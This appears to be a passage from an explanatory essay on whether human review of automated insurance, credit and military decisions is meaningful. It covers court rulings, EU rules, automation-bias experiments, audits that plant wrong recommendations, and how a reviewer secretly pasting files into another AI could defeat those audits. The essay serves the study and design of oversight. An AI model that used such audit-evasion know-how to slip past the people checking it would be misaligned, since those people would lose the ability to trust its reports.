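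The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add a person to the process, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines from 2018, under which a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

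Uber closed the accounts of drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. When the drivers challenged this in the Netherlands, Uber argued that a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed each case. A district court accepted this argument in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the accounts were closed. Importantly, the appeal court made Uber prove that the review was real, since the drivers had no access to the evidence.

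SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A bank turned down a woman with a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no useful remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. By the same reasoning, a European insurer using a system like PxDx would be making automated decisions if its doctors nearly always followed the software, even if they signed each one.

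The EU AI Act adds duties for the people who build and use "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust them, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations using the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The list includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but doesn't mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

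### What makes involvement meaningful

A 2025 UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The American and European rules together suggest what counts as meaningful involvement.

| The reviewer needs | Main basis | Evidence an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | GDPR guidelines, AI Act | what happened to reviewers who overruled the software |
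| Competence | SB 1120, Uber ruling | licences, training, results on test cases |
| Information about this case | SB 1120, GDPR guidelines | logs of the records opened |
| A real effect on the result | SCHUFA and Uber rulings | how often, and in which cases, reviewers disagreed |
| Enough time | implied by the others | time spent per case |

Day's account suggests another condition, that reviewers aren't penalized for being thorough. A doctor may have full authority to approve a claim and still know that too many careful reviews will ruin their monthly figures. An auditor would have to check targets and dismissals as well as the files.

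### How often people accept wrong advice

Even a reviewer who meets all these conditions may agree with a machine that is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved about 71% when its answers were right and 31% when they were wrong. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed that answer about four times in five. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

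In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Trained doctors can evidently still be misled by AI errors, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

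Experience partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%, compared with 80% and 82% when it was right.

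Explanations seem to help less than one might hope. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians the output of deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%. It still fell by 9 points when the researchers also showed them which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which should have exposed the bias.

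People may be no more likely to defer to machines than to each other. In three Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. A similar problem arises without AI when a doctor signs whatever a nurse prepares.

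None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a claims department. The participants knew they were in a study, and nobody judged them on speed. The planted errors were also frequent, so an attentive person had a chance to notice that the advice was unreliable. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 200 cases has no such chance and may do worse.

### Do such rules do more harm than good?

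In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Green also argues that the policies do harm by lending legitimacy to systems that officials might otherwise have rejected. An agency can weaken objections to a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will check each result, even though nobody has shown that the checking works. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before they begin.

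In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes human operators who absorb blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. California's rule that a denial must name a responsible clinician creates the same risk, because patients will know who signed but not who drew up the list of diagnoses or set the monthly targets.

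If the software becomes more accurate than the human reviewer, some of the reviewer's corrections will be mistakes. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

Still, the Cigna case is a poor reason to abolish the rules. The patients' lawsuit got past the judge partly because Cigna had promised that a doctor would decide. Without such promises or laws, nobody could have sued over the 1.2-second reviews. A required review also makes the insurer spend staff time on each denial, provided that the reviewer examines the case. And a reviewer can notice what isn't in the data, as Day did with the newborn. Better models will detect more of these mistakes, so that argument may weaken, but a patient will still need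 somebody with the power to correct a wrong decision.

Green mainly objects to untested oversight. The obvious remedy is to test it and to hold both the company and the doctor who signed responsible for the results.

### Audits that could work

The simplest audit measures time per case. It can show that a review was too short to be real, as the count of 121,000 denials does, but not that a longer review was good. A reviewer who knows about the audit can leave each file open for three minutes while reading something else. Recording which pages the reviewer opened makes this more tedious but doesn't prevent it.

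Override rates, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, are harder to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that nobody is paying attention or that the software is nearly always right. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are catching the errors. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who overrides 50 cases at random has the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, but catches only two or three of the errors on average.

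An auditor can get around this by mixing deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal workload. Airports have long done something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. At an insurer, the auditor could take denials that independent reviewers have overturned, such as van Terheyden's, change the identifying details, and return the cases to the queue with the original recommendation. A colleague would have to intercept the results before they reached a real patient's account.

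A reviewer who normally catches 70% of errors would miss five planted errors in a row only about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5), while one who catches 10% would miss all five 59% of the time. Five straight misses therefore increase the odds that the reviewer is careless by a factor of more than 200.

It is safer for the auditor to count catches across all 50 cases planted in a year than to search the record for the worst stretch. Even a good reviewer, who catches 70% of planted cases, has about an 8% chance of missing five in a row somewhere in the year. Over all 50, that reviewer should catch about 35, give or take six, and a careless one about five.

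Results also depend on how common the planted errors are. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching simulated baggage images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when one in 100 did. An audit with many planted errors will therefore make reviewers look more alert than they usually are. It may also make them more alert, which is a reason to run it permanently.

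Such tests can improve a review process as well as measure it. Duolingo's planted alerts, for example, led the company to rewrite its proctor guidelines. None of the American or European rules described here requires such an audit, though a regulator with the power to inspect software and case files could reasonably ask an insurer for one.

### A reviewer who secretly asks another AI

All these audits were designed for reviewers who openly work with a machine's recommendation. They are less effective if the reviewer privately pastes the file into a different model and copies its verdict. A good model may recognise a planted error more often than a tired doctor does. If it catches 90% of planted errors, the audit will rate a reviewer who copies its verdicts above an honest colleague who catches 70%.

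The law requires a clinician's judgement. If the clinician secretly defers to a second model, the insurer is relying on two models and no doctor without knowing it. Some patients would be better off with the second model's opinion, but if both models miss the same problem, nobody would notice, and the independent review would fail in the cases that need it.

An auditor could plant errors that people catch and models miss. Such errors are getting harder to devise, and each new model would catch some of them. Hidden instructions like ICML's could expose a reviewer who uploads the whole file, but not one who describes the case in their own words. Timing reviewers doesn't help much, because waiting for a chatbot can take as long as thinking.

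Controlling the workstation is more practical. Sending a patient's records to an unapproved chatbot will often breach confidentiality rules, and an insurer can log and punish this without proving who did the thinking, just as chess officials can punish a player for carrying a phone. The log would still miss a reviewer who pointed a phone at the screen. An auditor could also stop a reviewer shortly after a randomly chosen decision and ask, with the screen off, what the patient's history was and what would have changed the result. A reviewer who had only copied a verdict would struggle, but one who had read the model's reasoning carefully might do well, and it isn't obvious that this reviewer failed to exercise judgement.

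### Military decisions

Governments have begun to make similar promises about war. Pentagon policy requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released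 after the talks included this agreement.

"Involved" is a weaker standard than "under human control", and Cigna's doctors met the weaker one each time they clicked. An officer who approves a list of targets in batches would meet it too. The tests used for insurers could in principle apply here. A military could log the time its officers spend on each target and mix false targets into exercises, and it would have its own good reasons to do so. But it probably wouldn't show the results to a rival, since they would reveal how fast it can strike and which mistakes its officers miss. The patients suing Cigna could at least demand its internal documents, while neither the United States nor China has published a way to check what the other's officers do.
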